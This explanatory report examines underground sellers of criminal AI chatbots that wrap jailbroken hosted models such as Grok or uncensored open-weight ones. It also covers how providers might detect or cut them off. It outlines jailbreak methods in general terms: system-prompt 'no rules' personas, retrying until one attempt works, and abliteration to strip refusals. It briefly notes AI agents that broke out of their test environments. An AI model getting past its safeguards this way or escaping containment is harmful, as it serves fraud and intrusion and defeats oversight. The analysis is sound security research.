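The security company RED Security counted about five times as many offers of AI tools for attacks and fraud on underground forums as a year earlier, according to CNews' *На теневых форумах за год в пять раз выросло число предложений ИИ-инструментов* (2026). The number of services may have grown less, since one seller can post many advertisements, but investigators have examined only a small part of what is on offer.

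Some criminals run their own models instead of buying a chatbot, so a survey of products for sale would miss them. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) describes forum users with hacking experience who install uncensored models on their own machines to avoid account bans and keep their activity private. One of these models is a variant of a Mistral model.

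Other sellers offer tools meant to automate a whole attack, from studying the target to working inside its network. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* found that most of these tools build on open-source platforms for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Such tools do more than give users a chat interface to a jailbroken model, even if a mainstream model does some of the work. BI.ZONE adds that the attack is likely to fail if the user can't interpret the results and carry out the next step.

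TrendAI argued in 2024 that training is expensive and jailbreaks still work, which is a better reason than this sample to expect most working chatbots to be wrappers. Positive Technologies agrees, and expects sellers to keep using legitimate models unless training a good one becomes radically simpler and cheaper.

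## What resold models mean for criminals and for model providers

A wrapper can do no more than the model underneath it, and it does less whenever the jailbreak fails. Its customers are paying for access that they can't get, or would rather not get, under their own names. Because the seller depends on someone else's model, the provider can interfere, but only if it still controls the model. xAI controls Grok, while anyone who has downloaded Mixtral can run it without Mistral's permission.

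### What buyers get for their money

Security companies disagree about how much this access helps. ThreatDown argues that services like Kriminal give anyone, whatever their skill, access to the most advanced AI for about the price of a Netflix subscription. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* similarly argues that Luciferus, an uncensored service advertised underground, lowers the technical barrier to cybercrime because it has no guardrails. Positive Technologies instead describes a wave of sellers passing off general-purpose models as specialised ones.

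Both views can be right. Buyers mostly get what the underlying model could have given them directly, plus the maintained jailbreak and anonymous connection that TrendAI described in 2024. Kriminal takes cryptocurrency through a payment company that, according to ThreatDown, does not check customers' identities. A fraudster who expects to lose any account opened in their own name might well pay extra for anonymity.

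The jailbreak is worth less if buyers can find one themselves. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, used common techniques to get past the safeguards of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini (*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026). Each test took under 12 hours, though GAO noted that the time would vary with the user's experience.

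More capable criminals can build their own tools. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reported that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Trim did not need to buy a WormGPT, but Trim's customers may be in a similar position to keanu's.

Criminals use AI in real attacks. Positive Technologies and ITMO University collected 55 documented cases, in which attackers used it to study targets, write malicious code, work through stolen data and extort victims. In five cases the model acted with little or no human direction, but these included legal searches for software flaws and tests in which AI agents broke out of their test environment. The 55 cases show that AI is useful to criminals, but they don't show that wrappers are, because attackers could have done most of this with ordinary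 accounts.

Lin and colleagues got poor results from wrappers in 2023, but models have improved a great deal since. SpaceXAI, the newer trading name of xAI, reports in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) that Grok 4.6 scored 79.7% on CyberGym with its safeguards off. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce crashes and write working attacks for known software flaws. A wrapper that got past Grok's guardrails today could be far more useful than anything on sale in 2023.

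It would not automatically match that score, however, because SpaceXAI ran the test inside its own coding agent, which can run commands, check what went wrong and try again. A simple Telegram bot only returns text, so the customer has to run any commands and fix any errors. Kriminal is closer to a coding agent, since it can run some code in the browser and connect to programming tools, but its customers still need to know what to ask for.

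In June 2025 CyberScoop reported that US intelligence agencies, OpenAI and Google did not yet consider these models game changers for hacking groups tied to Russia, China and Iran. That judgement is now out of date. A year later, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now'* that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. The 2025 judgement was never much evidence about WormGPT's customers, because state hackers have trained staff and little need for a Telegram bot.

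The buyers who gain most are probably people with some skill who cannot keep a jailbreak working or do not want to use their own accounts. A complete beginner can use a wrapper to write a phishing email but would struggle to break into a company's network, even with the automated attack tools that BI.ZONE examined.

Price comparisons can exaggerate how much criminals save by using a chatbot. Lin and colleagues compared the most expensive service in their 2023 survey, at $199 a month, with a ready-made computer worm at $399. But the worm is a finished program, and a subscriber's chatbot may not be able to write one.

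### Where the model runs

keanu's and xzin0vich's bots looked much alike to their customers, but a provider could do very different things about them. Simonovich did not establish where xzin0vich ran Mixtral, so the table includes the main possibilities.

| Arrangement | Who receives the prompts | Who can cut off the model | What the seller can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok through xAI's API | xAI | xAI | open or steal another account, or switch models |
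| Grok through an intermediary | the intermediary and xAI | either company | use another intermediary, or go to xAI directly |
| Mixtral through a company that runs it for customers | that company | that company | move to another company |
| Mixtral on a rented server | the seller, on the hosting company's machine | the hosting company | rent another server and copy the model there |
| Mixtral on the seller's own computer | the seller | no company | carry on |

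If keanu used the Grok API, as Simonovich concluded, xAI would have received the jailbreak along with the customers' requests. xAI could have searched for the jailbreak's wording, blocked requests that contained it and closed the account that sent them. It could also have used the text to train later models to refuse such requests.

A filter for exact wording would not have worked for long, since keanu apparently rewrote the prompt within days. A filter for the general pattern, a character who has no rules, is harder to evade, but it would also catch people writing fiction or testing the security of their own chatbots. The provider would have to decide how many innocent users to inconvenience.

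Providers can also end a service without meaning to. On 4 January 2024 OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, two old models that lacked effective guardrails. Lin and colleagues attribute the end of WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT to that retirement. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT had come as source code, but the code no longer worked unchanged once the model it called was gone. A buyer could have edited it to call a newer OpenAI model, but that model would have had guardrails, and neither product included a jailbreak.

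By March 2024, only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked. Three had lost their models, and BadGPT and EscapeGPT became inaccessible when the websites hosting them shut down. Those still working included FreedomGPT, which appeared to use an open-weight model, and CodeGPT and MakerGPT, which relied on jailbreak prompts and so did not depend on one unguarded model.

### Why closing an account may not be enough

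A seller who loses an account can open another under a false name or use a stolen API key, the code that identifies a paying customer to the provider. The seller can also go through an intermediary. SpaceXAI lists OpenRouter, Vercel, Cloudflare and several other companies that give customers access to Grok 4.6. If a seller's requests come through one of these, SpaceXAI may need that company's help to identify the sender.

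According to ThreatDown, each of Kriminal's suppliers sees only part of the business. Cloudflare handles its web traffic, NowPayments its payments, and Google Cloud its hosting. Anyone trying to shut it down faces what ThreatDown calls "a dozen separate abuse-desk tickets" rather than one criminal server to seize.

This is much less true of xAI than of the payment company, which sees a transfer but not what the customer bought. xAI supplies Kriminal's main model, so it should receive the jailbreak along with the requests, which is enough to recognise the abuse without seeing the rest of the business. Closing Kriminal's account would disable its main product until the operators found a replacement. That might not take long, because they already had Mistral and Meta models set up through OpenRouter.

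ThreatDown does not report that any supplier took action. According to its model card, Grok 4.6 is subject to xAI's acceptable use policy, but the policy only stops a reseller if xAI detects the breach and enforces it. Mixtral's Apache 2.0 licence does not restrict what people use the model for, so Mistral could not invoke it against xzin0vich merely because the bot helped criminals.

Reporting abuse has not always worked either. In autumn 2023, Lin and colleagues told Poe and FlowGPT about the malicious chatbots on their platforms. By March 2024, 87 of the 125 on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available, and the researchers found no clear evidence that their reports had caused the rest to be removed. XXXGPT's seller kept a demonstration copy on Poe throughout the eight months the researchers watched it.

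### How well Grok resists jailbreaks

xAI has published test results for several Grok models since Cato's report, and on paper the guardrails look strong. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the version that reasons before answering complied with 2% of harmful requests when the testers put a jailbreak in the system prompt. This is the method that keanu used. For the version that answers immediately, the figure rounded to zero.

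Oddly, adding a jailbreak apparently made Grok more likely to refuse in the same tests. Without one, the two versions answered 7% and 5% of the harmful requests. The jailbreaks may have been so recognisable that they triggered refusals. If so, the results are weak evidence about a prompt that a seller has refined until it works.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports test results with the company's refusal policy included in the system prompt. A reseller writes their own system prompt and would leave that policy out, so the results apply to a wrapper only if xAI itself adds the policy.

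xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that system-prompt jailbreaks succeeded so rarely that the rate rounded to zero. But the model complied with 30% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks that AI agents carry out with software tools. That gap is worrying because services like Kriminal sell agents as well as chat. xAI said it would look into further measures, including real-time monitoring.

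The card for Grok 4.6, from August 2026, has no separate figure for system-prompt jailbreaks. It gives these results instead:

| Test | Grok 4.5 complied | Grok 4.6 complied |
|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreaks, including ones SpaceXAI discovered | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT, a published test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Jailbreaks spread over long conversations | not reported | 1.0% |

So resistance improved on one test and worsened on another. Even these low rates are averages over many attacks, and a reseller needs only one that works, which they can then add to the start of every customer's request. Retrying also helps, since if each attempt had an independent 3.9% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 55% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some jailbreaks almost always fail and others work repeatedly, but a seller can discard the ones that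 fail.

In July 2026, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that researchers at the security company Mindgard had bypassed the safeguards on Grok's image generator with a simple prompt. Grok refused each time Axios tried the prompt, and Mindgard explained that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Image safeguards differ from text safeguards, so this does not show that a WormGPT prompt would work.

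Kriminal does not either. Its prompt contains a jailbreak, but ThreatDown did not publish a test of how often it produced harmful answers. Its code also named Grok 3 models, which predate all these results. If xAI leaves an older model available, a seller can choose it over one with stronger safeguards, much as WolfGPT's seller chose Davinci-002.

Grok 4.6 is no longer the newest version. SpaceX released Grok 4.7 in September 2026, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

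### Models that no provider can switch off

Tighter controls on hosted models may push sellers towards uncensored open-weight ones. For example, Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, describes Luciferus as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude. Criminals who switched would get somewhat weaker models, given the lag of five to 13 months that Positive Technologies estimated. Blocking resellers therefore delays criminals' access to better models, possibly by longer than that estimate in practice, since the leaked service was using a model from 2023.

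Such models are easy to find. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They started with 17,104 models, most of which they found by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored". The rest came from searches for mainstream model names, a directory and existing applications. They could not test every model, so they used the relationships between models to identify the uncensored ones.

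Researchers built a map linking each model to the models and datasets used to make it. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and another 1,218 as censored, then trained a program to classify the rest from their descriptions and their links in the map. For instance, a model fine-tuned from an uncensored one on harmful text is probably uncensored too. To check the results, the researchers sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models the program had flagged as uncensored. They judged all 84 to be uncensored, although these models answered only 69% of the requests on average, compared with 23% for 22 censored models.

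The total is not a count of criminal tools. About 75% of the models are compressed copies, made to run on cheaper hardware. The total also includes Mistral-7B-v0.1 and GPT-J, which their makers released without guardrails and which people have downloaded for many purposes. Only 413 models, under 4%, had descriptions or tags mentioning offensive cybersecurity, while 3,446 mentioned sexual or other adult role-play.

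The same study has better evidence about crime, and those numbers are much smaller. The researchers found 32 listings involving uncensored models among 16,106 from three underground forums. Twenty promoted applications, and in the others experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for products like WormGPT. These instructions support the view that paying customers are buying convenience. The researchers call their model count a lower bound because other sites also host such models, but more models would not necessarily mean more criminals.

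In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration removes guardrails by finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and editing the model's parameters to suppress it. It needs no further training, and free software can now do it automatically in minutes.

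Deleting these models from one site would not remove copies elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied, about a third, on at least one of five other platforms, and nobody can count the private copies. Developers of open-weight models also cannot see how people use them, as NPR points out. If xzin0vich ran Mixtral at home, Mistral would have had no prompts to examine or account to close.

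### What stricter controls would cost

Security professionals ask many of the same questions as criminals. A tester who has permission to attack a client's network may need working attack code, and a malware analyst may need to know how a virus avoids detection. A model cannot verify that permission, so if it refuses every request that looks dangerous, it also refuses people with legitimate reasons to ask.

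In SpaceXAI's own cybersecurity test, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the requests that SpaceXAI thought it should refuse, compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok refused none of the harmless requests. But SpaceXAI counted borderline and dual-use requests, meaning those with both legitimate and harmful uses, among the requests to refuse. A penetration tester might regard some of those refusals as failures, so Grok's low figure is not purely a gain in safety.

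SpaceXAI wrote that refusing routine biological work can hamper the detection of disease outbreaks, and that it considers this risk as serious as the risk of helping someone with malicious intent. The same reasoning applies to security work, where a refusal can leave a flaw unfixed.

Providers could instead check identities and give vetted professionals more freedom. This would probably suit large security companies better than students or independent researchers, who may have no employer to vouch for them. It would also make a vetted account more valuable to steal.

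Restricting open-weight models would also have drawbacks. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing guardrails, objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and argues that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. The models are still useful to criminals, but counting only their misuse would leave out this drawback of restricting them.

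Lin and colleagues want Hugging Face to look for uncensored models itself rather than wait for user reports. But deleting every model on their own list would remove Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has been downloaded nearly 20 million times, and criminals could keep the copies they already have. A narrower rule against models trained specifically for harm would leave most legitimate users unaffected, but it would not cover the ordinary Mixtral that xzin0vich may have been using, which needed only a system prompt to become WormGPT.
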